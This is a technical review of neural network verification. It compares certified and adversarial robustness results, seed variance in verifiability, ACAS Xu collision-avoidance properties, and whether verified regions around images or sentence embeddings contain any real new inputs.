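Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that a classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper limit on the share where the classifier is both correct and stable, and it has often been much too high. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that resisted known attacks and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

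The main defence without a guarantee is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the usual test allows each colour value to change by up to 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten networks from a public leaderboard for this limit, and their accuracy under attack ranges from 43.2% to 70.7%. Brau and colleagues put the record at 74%, presumably for the same limit. The developers of the record network trained it on 300 million generated images. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

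Certified accuracy is much lower for the same radius. The table sets the two certified results from the last section beside some of the best for Euclidean distance:

| Region around each test image | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value ± 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Each colour value ± 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
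| Euclidean distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| Euclidean distance 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| Euclidean distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |

The Euclidean figures look better partly because the regions are smaller in most directions. For these photographs, the largest cube that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 has ε = 0.65/255.

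The 74% and the 35.5% belong to different networks. For the first, 74% is only an upper limit, and no proof shows how far below it the true figure lies. Kaulen and colleagues trained networks using other researchers' published settings, and for some of these both an upper and a lower limit are available. One of them, trained for ε = 2/255, has a test accuracy of 80.0%. Its accuracy under attack is 68.8%, and linear relaxation certifies 50.1%, so almost a fifth of the test images withstand the attack but are not certified. Branch and bound can settle most such cases, and the researchers who published the settings had used it to certify 63.2% for their own network. For ε = 8/255, the corresponding limits were closer, at 38.1% and 32.3%, even without branch and bound.

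### What provability costs in test accuracy

The first two networks in the table have much lower test accuracy than conventional networks. The reference network in *VanillaBench* (2026) scores 99.4%, but its design is also different, so not all of the gap is due to training for provability.

There are two reasons to expect a loss of accuracy. First, the network has to keep the boundaries between labels away from the training images, which rules out some accurate but fragile ways of telling classes apart. Second, it has to satisfy the verifier's interval bounds, which are loose, so training penalises some networks that are in fact robust. Only the first reason applies to adversarial training. *VanillaBench* finds that adversarial training lowers test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.8 to 7.8 points compared with conventional networks of the same design. This suggests that at 8/255 the second reason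 accounts for much more of the loss than the first, although adversarially trained networks have often also had more training images.

How large the loss is also depends on tuning. Every common method of certified training has settings that exchange test accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers had usually compared the methods at one setting each. Kaulen and colleagues instead let an optimiser try 300 combinations of settings on each task and recorded the best trade-offs it found. They compared four methods:

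- IBP trains on interval bounds, with some weight on ordinary accuracy.
- CROWN-IBP tightens the intervals with linear relaxation.
- SABR calculates intervals only for a smaller box around an adversarial example.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the loss that the interval bounds allow.

| Method | ε | Published results: test / certified | After retuning: test / certified |
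|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.8% / 59.9% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.1% / 63.2% | 80.0% / 64.0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.3% / 33.4% | 55.1% / 33.8% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 53.4% / 35.4% | 55.3% / 34.5% |

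Some of the reported loss in test accuracy was therefore avoidable. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of test accuracy without losing any certified accuracy, though the original result also came from a different network design. At 2/255, the two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, have higher test and certified accuracy than the older ones. At 8/255, all four methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that there has been little progress at large radii since interval training began.

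Even the retuned figures are too favourable, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255.

More training data can improve both test accuracy and certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set of one of their Lipschitz networks. Its test accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%.

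The loss of test accuracy from training for provable behaviour can almost disappear on an easier task. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Kaulen and colleagues used interval training to obtain a test accuracy of 98.5% and a certified accuracy of 94.0% for ε = 0.3. Conventional networks reach a test accuracy of about 99.5%, roughly one point higher, but it is hard to tell from their test scores that they lack comparable guarantees.

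### Ten networks with nearly the same test score

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small four-layer MNIST networks by conventional methods. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their mean test accuracy was 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, or about six of the 10,000 test images.

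Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the ε-balls around the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per ball. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved that a network's answer was constant throughout the ball for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. A network one standard deviation below the mean would have a verifiability of 25% and a network one standard deviation above it would have 83%, a difference that their test scores would barely reveal.

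The second task was to decide whether images of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory show frost. Le and Cao reduced the images to MNIST's size and grey scale and trained ten more networks to about 84% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points.

They also compared each network's result on the first 50 images with its result on the other 50, to find out whether a seed that does well on some images does well on others. The last column shows the correlation between the two results across the ten networks.

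| Images | ε | Mean verifiability | Standard deviation, points | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
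| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

On MNIST, the correlations show that the differences come from the networks and not from the choice of images, since a network that does well on one half of the images almost always does well on the other. Differences in test accuracy between seeds don't seem to carry over in this way. Le and Cao cite earlier work by Jordan in which seeds that scored better on one test set did no better on a second, with a correlation of 0.031. On this evidence, picking the best of ten seeds by test score is mostly picking at random, while a verifier can find large differences that persist on new digits.

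Le and Cao interpret the weaker Mars correlations as a failure to generalise. A simpler explanation is that those ten networks did not differ much. With 100 images, sampling error alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and most of the Mars standard deviations are between 4.9 and 6.3. When the real differences are that small, results from the two halves should correlate only weakly. A correlation from ten networks is also very imprecise. For the lowest value, 0.311, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

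The experiment's design exaggerates the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 points. Training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4% test accuracy, which kept the test scores close together. The chosen radii also lie where mean verifiability changes fastest. It falls by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network that tolerated changes only a seventh larger than average could therefore score about 30 points higher at ε = 0.007. Reporting the typical radius that each network tolerates would make the ten networks look more alike.

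The results also depend on both how robust a network is and how easy it is to verify. A ball counts against the network if the verifier finds a counterexample in it or runs out of time after five minutes, so "not proved" may not mean that the network fails there. Some seeds may have produced networks that take longer to verify because more of their neurons switch modes inside the ball. Le and Cao chose the five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN settled few further queries after that point in the 2025 verification competition. Time-outs are therefore less likely to explain most of the spread between seeds, but a count of counterexamples for each seed would be better evidence.

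Le and Cao also surveyed eleven publications on certified training. The largest improvement in certified accuracy was 9.85 points, and none of the publications gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao call such improvements unconvincing because the variation between seeds in their own networks was larger. Their request for confidence intervals is reasonable, but their networks were not trained for provability, and the variation seems to be much smaller for networks that are. When Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, so an improvement of several points would be hard to attribute to a lucky seed.

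### When nearly every point is a real situation

A guarantee over a region is most useful when nearly every point in the region could occur in use. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Developers proposed neural networks to make the system smaller. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards another aircraft instead of away from it.

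Each network is small, with 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Almost any combination of input values within the permitted ranges describes a possible encounter, whereas changing the pixels of a photograph independently usually gives an image that no camera would produce.

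Tests cannot densely cover the input space of a network with even five input variables. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a test set of 96,056 encounters with known correct advisories. Spread evenly, that many points would give only about ten values for each variable. A network could give the correct advisory at every point and still give a bad one between them.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. This property covers a whole box of distances, angles and speeds. It follows from the system's purpose, so it does not depend on a labelled example at the centre of the box. Later work by the same group checked four of the properties on all 45 networks. The other six apply to one network each, which brings the total to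 the 186 collision-avoidance queries in the competition that Ladner and colleagues report.

Each of the 47 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found is a specific encounter that engineers can examine and simulate. Not every violation is dangerous. For example, one property requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A network that violates it may order a needless turn, which is less dangerous than turning into the other aircraft's path. The verifier's 139 proofs rule out violations everywhere in the boxes of inputs they cover, including between the test points.

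A counterexample does not show how often a network breaks a rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate guaranteed limits on this for ACAS Xu and other systems. Their program divides the inputs into boxes and uses CROWN to prove that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then divides the undecided boxes further, beginning with the most probable one. To choose the cuts, it samples points and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to breaking the rule. Because the boxes do not overlap, their probabilities add up:

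total probability of the safe boxes ≤ P(safe) ≤ 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes.

For example, if the safe boxes have a total probability of 0.97 and the unsafe ones 0.01, the network satisfies the rule with a probability between 0.97 and 0.99. The program stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes is low enough. Li and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the limits hold only if real encounters follow it too. The proofs for individual boxes do not need this assumption.

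All these results concern one advisory at a time, but an encounter is a sequence of advisories and movements. Some other queries in the competition include the movement. Ladner and colleagues describe nine control tasks with two to six variables, such as positions and speeds, in which the network to be verified also contains a model of how the machine moves. The verifier has to prove that, from any safe state in the permitted range of these variables, the machine will still be in a safe state after the next step. Because the same proof applies at every step, a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe indefinitely, provided that the model of its movement is accurate.

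## Do regions around known images contain the images a classifier will meet?

The collision-avoidance proofs cover boxes in which almost every point represents a possible encounter. A ball around a photograph also contains infinitely many points, but it may contain no photograph that the classifier will ever receive. A valid input is a point that some real image, sensor reading or sentence can produce. A proof adds assurance about future use only if its regions contain valid inputs that nobody has tested and that the classifier may receive.

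### Splitting the error rate

Let V be the union of all the verified regions. Their coverage, c, is the probability that an input met in use falls inside V. Every input is either inside or outside, so

P(error) = c·P(error, given X inside V) + (1 − c)·P(error, given X outside V).

The verifier has proved that the classifier gives every input in V the label intended for the region's centre. If that label is right for every valid input in the region, the first term is zero. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside V, where the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The proof alone therefore shows only that the total error rate is at most 1 − c, which is 99.9% if the coverage c is 0.1%.

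The nearest-neighbour classifier shows how large the second term can be. It stores all its training images and gives a new image the label of the closest one. If a training image is at distance d from the closest one with another label, the classifier's answer stays the same within a distance of d/2 around it. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested this classifier on 45 tasks, each of which was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. In every task, it was correct throughout the cube with ε = 8/255 around every training image. Its accuracy on test images averaged only 75%, where guessing would give 50%. No test image was in the cube of a training image from another class, so all the errors lay outside the cubes.

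### How far new images are from known ones

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distance between MNIST images of the same digit as the largest difference in any one pixel. For every digit, even the two closest images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels from black to nearly white, so two images that look alike can be almost 1 apart.

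Larger balls would contain more images, but the network's answer may not be constant across them. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2 from it, which the network labels 8. The same training image is the closest one to a test image of a 1, but the two are more than 0.2 apart. Any ball around the training image that contains the test image therefore also contains the adversarial example, so no verifier can prove that the answer is constant there. Networks trained for provability can be verified on larger balls, but these may still contain no new images. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, found no MNIST test images in balls with ε = 0.2 around known images.

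Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found that only 18% of test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, have the same label as their closest training image. For the other 82%, the closest training image belongs to another class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that no CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.22 of a training image from another class. About 82% of the test images are therefore at least 0.22 away from every training image, which is seven times the usual ε of 8/255.

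The same reasoning works for other collections. Restricted ImageNet, in the table, consists of images from some of the ImageNet classes.

| Images | Distance | Usual radius | Share of test images known to be far from every training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Largest pixel change | 0.1 | 21% are at least 0.81 away |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest pixel change | 0.031 | 82% are at least 0.22 away |
| Restricted ImageNet | Largest pixel change | 0.005 | 79% are at least 0.27 away |
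| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.14 to 1 | 65% are at least 2.8 away |

(The main table in Park and colleagues prints the shares of mismatched labels under the heading "Test Accuracy". The figures here come from their appendix, which has them the right way round.)

The remaining 18% of CIFAR-10 test images could be closer, but a count of near-duplicates limits how many are. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a network to find similar pairs of test and training images, which a person then inspected. They found that 286 of the 10,000 test images nearly repeat a training image. Most were the same photograph after a shift, a change of scale or a change of colour. None belonged to the category in which almost all pixels are approximately identical, which would include any test image within 8/255 of a training image. So the usual balls around the training images probably contain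 few or no test images, and almost certainly not more than 3%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts about 800 near-duplicates, but it includes any pair that shows the same object in the same pose, and such images can differ greatly in individual pixels.

Collecting more images would help little. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) compares the CIFAR test images with the 80 million small web images from which CIFAR was drawn, a collection about 1,600 times the size of the training set. Most images within a Euclidean distance of 3.0 of a test image were duplicates of it.

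Proofs are also least needed for duplicates. One of the networks that Barz and Denzler trained made no errors on test images with a duplicate in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. Even if all 286 of these images were inside verified regions, the proofs would cover only 2.9% of the test set, and the error rate on the rest would be 5.4%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain in theory why balls cover so little. They model images as points on a surface with k dimensions, where k is the number of independent ways in which the images vary, inside a space with one dimension per pixel. To cover a k-dimensional cube of side s with balls of radius r, a regular grid needs

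(√k·s / 2r)^k

known images. For k = 10, s = 1 and r = 0.1, that is about a trillion.

The balls around all those images would contain every unaltered image, but an attacker could easily produce altered images outside them. An attacker who starts from any valid image and changes it by up to r can reach every point within a distance r of the surface. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, in a space of 784 dimensions the trillion balls would fill at most about three billionths of this set, so almost every altered image would be outside them.

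### How many images a ball contains

A ball without any new photographs still contains altered copies of the image at its centre. Computers usually store a pixel's brightness in 8 bits, as one of 256 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. If ε allows a change of up to m levels in either direction, each pixel can take up to 2m + 1 values, and an image with 784 pixels has up to (2m + 1)^784 versions in the ball. Pixels near black or white can take fewer values because the scale ends at 0 and 1.

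| ε | Levels each pixel can move | 28 × 28 images in the ball, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/255 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 3^784, about 10^374 |
| 2/255 | 2 | 5^784, about 10^548 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 17^784, about 10^965 |

Proving something about all 5^784 (about 10^548) images in a ball around a known image is an achievement, because no amount of testing could check them all. But the number of images in a ball does not determine how likely the classifier is to receive one of them. If the classifier mostly receives new scenes, all these versions of an old image together may have a probability close to zero.

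When ε is below 1/255, the ball contains infinitely many points but only one 8-bit image. Proving that the classifier's answer is constant throughout the ball therefore gives no more information about stored images than running the network once. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes an idealised assumption, attributed to Goodfellow and colleagues, that a change smaller than the precision of the pixels cannot alter an image's true class. The assumption is safe only because no stored image can contain such a change.

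Some published radii may be below this limit. In Le and Cao's comparison of random seeds, the radii for the Mars images range from 0.0003 to 0.0009. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each of those balls contains a single 8-bit image. The MNIST radii of 0.006 and 0.007 would allow a change of one grey level, and 0.008 would just allow two. But Le and Cao normalised their images and do not state whether the radii apply before or after that step. Normalising usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. If the radii apply after normalising, 0.008 corresponds to a brightness change of about 0.0025, and each MNIST ball would also contain a single image.

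The Mars radii are below the limit in either case. They could still matter if shrinking the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels produced values between the grey levels and the program did not round them. The results can also be used to compare how close the networks' boundaries are to the images. But a counterexample a verifier finds in such a small ball may be a point that no stored image can produce.

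### Regions defined by active neurons

Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by which neurons are active instead of by distance. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest unconstrained. Its region contains all inputs that meet these requirements, however far apart the inputs are.

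The two-neuron network from the earlier section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), shows how this works. It outputs B when h2 is greater than h1. The pattern "h1 inactive, h2 active" holds wherever x1 is at most x2 and x1 + x2 is above 0.5. The output there is always B, because h1 is zero and h2 is positive. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, this region covers 44% of the possible inputs, while the largest square around (0.6, 0.4) on which a verifier can prove the output is constant covers less than 9%. Not every pattern gives a constant output. When both neurons are active, the output is B at (0.6, 0.4) but A at (0.6, 0.2).

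To find a pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the network on all training images of that digit. If at least a fraction δ of the images activate a neuron, the pattern requires that neuron to be active. If at most 1 − δ of them do, it requires the neuron to be inactive. A lower δ adds requirements and makes the region smaller. An ordinary verifier can then try to prove that every input in the region gets the right label. The requirements make the proof easier because they fix many neurons as active or inactive in advance.

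The table counts how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the patterns for a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Images of other digits that follow the pattern, total for all ten patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network gives the label 1 to every input that follows the pattern, with no limit on distance. The pattern holds for 959 (84%) of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1. The abstract describes this 84% as a share of "the data on MNIST", although it refers to only one digit. With δ = 1, the region contains 1,124 of those images but also some counterexamples.

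In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues enlarge the regions by removing requirements that the proof does not need. Their basic algorithm starts with a verified pattern and goes through its neurons one at a time. It removes the requirement on each neuron, runs the verifier again, and restores the requirement if the proof no longer succeeds. The result is a minimal pattern, from which no further requirement can be dropped without losing the proof, unless a run reached its five-minute limit. The same digit may have several minimal patterns.

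| Digit | Neurons in the pattern, before / after | Share of that digit's test images in the region, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 / 480 | 71.5% / 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 / 491 | 70.1% / 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 / 506 | 75.2% / 97.5% |

The starting figure for the digit 1 is 70% here and 84% in the other publication, although both use the same benchmark network and the same δ. The gain from removing requirements is still large. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons at once, needed about 30 verifier runs instead of more than 700, and its regions contained 93–94% of the test images.

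Unlike balls, these regions contain many new images, but a proof about them is weaker evidence that the labels are right. For example, the set of all inputs that a network labels 1 has a constant label by definition, even though it includes the images that the network wrongly labels 1. An activation pattern is more restrictive, but its boundaries also come from the network being examined. In a small ball, we can assume the intended label stays the same because a person can hardly see the changes. We can't assume this in a region that spans thousands of different images, so only labelled test images can show how often the label is right. Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits when δ = 0.99, so the table's second row describes 7,839 different images. Of these, 24 (0.3%) follow the pattern of a wrong digit. That figure is a test result, with the usual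 sampling error.

The evidence is thinner for larger tasks. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 experiments combined patterns with balls. At ε = 0.12, ten times the radius that the verifier could handle without patterns, the verifier proved the claim for three of seven images, ruling out only one wrong label for each. This radius is still well below the 0.22 that separates most test images from all training images. The follow-up also estimates patterns for VGG-19, a large network trained on ImageNet, but no current verifier can check them. The method may suit tasks with few inputs better. In one type of encounter in the ACAS Xu system, balls around three reference points covered 4% of the area where the right advice is a weak left turn, while a minimal pattern covered 32%.

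### Certificates for each new input

Researchers designed balls to deal with tampering and noise around a given image, not to predict new scenes, so the complaint that balls contain no new photographs has a good answer. A program can also calculate a certificate for each new input as it arrives, so no one has to rely on balls around old images. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) defines the certified radius for any input, whether or not a training image is nearby.

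For a nearest-neighbour classifier, let a be the distance from an input to the closest training image with the chosen label, and b the distance to the closest with any other label. By Hagai and Weiss's first theorem, the classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of (b − a)/2 from the input. If a is 5 and b is 6, the certified radius is 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, the classifier was correct and stable throughout the cube with ε = 8/255 around 59% of the test images, even though hardly any of them can lie in such a cube around a training image.

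Lipschitz certificates are fast enough to calculate for every input, but branch and bound can take minutes, which is too slow for many uses.

A certificate around the image a classifier receives can rule out successful tampering without access to the original. If an attacker changed the image by at most ε and the certified radius around the altered version is at least ε, the original lies within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same label. This guarantee does not cover attackers who can make larger changes.

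The certificate does not establish that the label is right. Nobody knows the intended label of a new input, so the ball around it is not a verified region in the sense used above. Every certified input is now inside a region, but the error rate inside is no longer zero. To find out how far to trust certified answers, developers have to use labelled test data:

P(correct, given a certificate) = certified accuracy / share of inputs that receive a certificate.

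For example, if 70% of inputs receive a certificate and the certified accuracy is 66%, about 94% of the certified answers are right. A system that rejected every input without a certificate would then turn away 30% of ordinary, untampered images.

Geng and colleagues suggest that verified activation patterns could also serve as certificates. The verifier checks the patterns in advance, so checking whether a new input follows one takes a single run of the network. But that run also produces the label, so the proof adds nothing to what the user knows about the network's answer. A match does show that the input activates the network in the way typical for its class, but labelled tests are needed to measure how reliably this indicates a correct label.

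In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues tried the estimated VGG-19 patterns as a defence. They made 100 adversarial examples for each of a selection of correctly classified images, and none followed the pattern for its original class. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than actual use, where a monitor has only the network's output label. It would have to check the pattern for that label, which an adversarial example might follow.

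## Why can a verified region around an embedded sentence contain no new sentence?

A ball around a photograph can be worth verifying even if it contains no other photograph, because an attacker can alter the pixels and submit the result. A text classifier, however, usually receives a vector that another program has calculated from the user's words, and the user controls only the words. A point near the vector of a known sentence therefore matters only if some sentence produces it. If a cube centred on that vector contains no other sentence's vector, developers learn no more from a proof about the cube than from running the classifier once on the known sentence.

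### From a sentence to a vector

An embedding is a function E that turns a sentence s into a vector of fixed length. E is usually a transformer trained to give nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A much smaller network N then labels the vector, so the complete system computes N(E(s)).

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) describes software that prepares such systems for verification. The software uses Sentence-BERT to embed each sentence as 384 numbers, then applies principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the sentences differ most. In Casadio and colleagues' main experiments, 30 numbers remained, and N was a network with 128 hidden neurons, two outputs and about 4,200 parameters.

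The verifier examines only N, because the transformers are too large. Even the basic version of BERT, an early language model, has about 110 million parameters. A successful proof therefore establishes that

for every vector v in the region, N(v) = the intended label.

Verifying a region does not establish which sentences have their vectors in it. The mismatch between a region and the sentences it is meant to represent is called the embedding gap.

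### Why most vectors belong to no sentence

One could number all possible sentences, but no numbered list can include every point of a cube, so almost no vector is the embedding of a sentence. This alone does not show that a cube lacks any new sentences, since it could still contain a million.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^40 strings of ten words, nearly all of them nonsense. The smallest box that encloses all the sentences in one of Casadio and colleagues' datasets has a volume of about 6 × 10^-5. A cube with ε = 0.005 has sides of 0.01, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.01^30 = 10^-60. The box has room for about 6 × 10^55 such cubes. By this rough count, nearly all of them would be empty even if every ten-word string were in a different one.

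The cube around a known sentence can exclude all others, even though the embedding groups similar sentences together and should make other sentences more common nearby. A sentence is inside the cube only if all 30 of its coordinates are within ε of the centre's. Suppose a rewording has an 80% chance of being close enough in each coordinate, independently of the others. Its chance of being inside the cube is then 0.8^30, or about 0.1%.

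Researchers cannot list the sentences in a region by running the embedding backwards, because most vectors do not correspond to any sentence, and the reduction from 384 numbers to 30 gives many different vectors the same result. They can only embed candidate sentences and check whether each one falls inside the region.

This also makes counterexamples hard to interpret. Casadio and colleagues contributed the sentence queries in the yearly verification competition, where α,β-CROWN settled all of them, more than half with a counterexample. Each counterexample is a vector that N labels wrongly, but there may be no message that produces it. The difficulty is in choosing regions that contain sentences, since the proofs themselves are now easy. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, at least eleven programs proved one of these queries, each in under 11 seconds.

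### Small cubes and large cubes

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets in which a missed message could have legal or medical consequences. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 messages, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. Several laws and bills require a chatbot to answer that question truthfully. The second dataset contains 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 other queries. A chatbot that recognises a medical query can avoid giving advice. The classifiers' test accuracy was 93.57% on R-U-A-Robot and 94.49% on the medical dataset.

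The regions were cubes around the known sentences of the positive class, which were the robot questions and the medical queries. To find out how many new sentences the cubes contained, Casadio and colleagues automatically altered the known ones. Some changes affected single letters, as in "Are you a ronot?". Others deleted, repeated or reordered words, negated a verb or changed its tense. For the medical queries they also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences. Generalisability is the percentage of these new sentences whose vectors fall inside the cubes.

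| Regions | Average volume | Proved by ERAN: robot / medical | New sentences inside, proved or not: robot / medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10^-60 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10^-30 | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| One box around the whole class | 10^-10 to 10^-9 | 0% / 0% | 50.91% / 37.13% |

Almost all the small cubes can be verified, but almost none contain a new sentence. In the medical case, they contained 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Reporting only the 97.86% verification rate would make this classifier look thoroughly verified. According to earlier work on ANTONIO, such a result "does not give us more assurance than just measuring neural network accuracy".

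The larger cubes are ten times as wide, so their volume is 10^30 times as large. They contain far more of the new sentences, but the verifier could prove almost none of these cubes. The box in the last row initially enclosed the whole positive class, and Casadio and colleagues then trimmed it to exclude every known negative sentence. It still contained many positive sentences, but no verifier could prove it.

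Part of this conflict comes from the verifier, ERAN, which uses linear relaxation and is incomplete. When Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on the larger cubes, it verified 1.79% of them for the robot questions and 37.96% for the medical queries. The conflict is therefore severe for the robot questions but much milder for the medical queries than it appears in the table.

### Boxes drawn around rewordings

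A cube extends equally far in every direction, but the vectors of similar sentences spread further in some directions than in others. Casadio and colleagues therefore draw each region around the vectors of a sentence and several rewordings of it. In each coordinate, the region runs from the smallest value among these vectors to the largest. They call this box a semantic subspace.

For example, suppose a sentence has the two-dimensional vector (0.2, 0.1) and two rewordings have the vectors (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It includes the corner (0.2, 0.3), which is not close to any of the three sentences. Because the three points lie on a diagonal line, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would shrink the box to a thin strip around them. Casadio and colleagues rotate the whole dataset this way before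 drawing boxes.

The smallest convex region around the vectors would be tighter still, but it takes too long to compute. The number of steps grows like p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is nearly five trillion for seven points in 30 dimensions. In addition, most verifiers accept only boxes.

For the robot questions, Casadio and colleagues drew a box around each sentence and six versions with changed words. These boxes had an average volume of 1.28 × 10^-30, close to that of the larger cubes, but contained 47.67% of the new sentences, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes.

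The 47.67% figure includes sentences in all the word-level boxes, the large majority of which Marabou could not verify. The share of sentences covered by a guarantee must be lower, but these experiments did not measure it.

For the medical queries, Casadio and colleagues drew the boxes around rewordings from Polyjuice. These boxes were on average 200 times as large as the cubes but contained only 28 more new sentences (28.74% against 28.49%). Marabou verified 61.57% of the boxes, compared with 37.96% of the cubes.

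Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the shape of the word-level boxes, since their average volume is similar to that of the cubes. But when volumes differ by powers of ten, a few very large boxes can dominate the average. If most of the word-level boxes are much smaller than their average, their size may explain some of the advantage in proofs. Comparing median volumes would be fairer.

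### Training inside the boxes

The ordinary classifiers had not been trained on these regions. To prepare them, Casadio and colleagues tried data augmentation, which adds the rewordings to the training data, and adversarial training. The usual adversarial attack searches a cube, so they adapted it to boxes by making the step size in each direction depend on the box's width in that direction.

| Training | Robot: test accuracy | Robot: word-level boxes proved | Medical: test accuracy | Medical: Polyjuice boxes proved |
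|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 94.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewordings added to the data | 94.6% | 11.3% | 93.2% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial, in cubes with ε = 0.05 | 92.2% | 41.9% | 95.0% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial, in the boxes | 92.4% | 45.1% | 93.5% | 82.2% |

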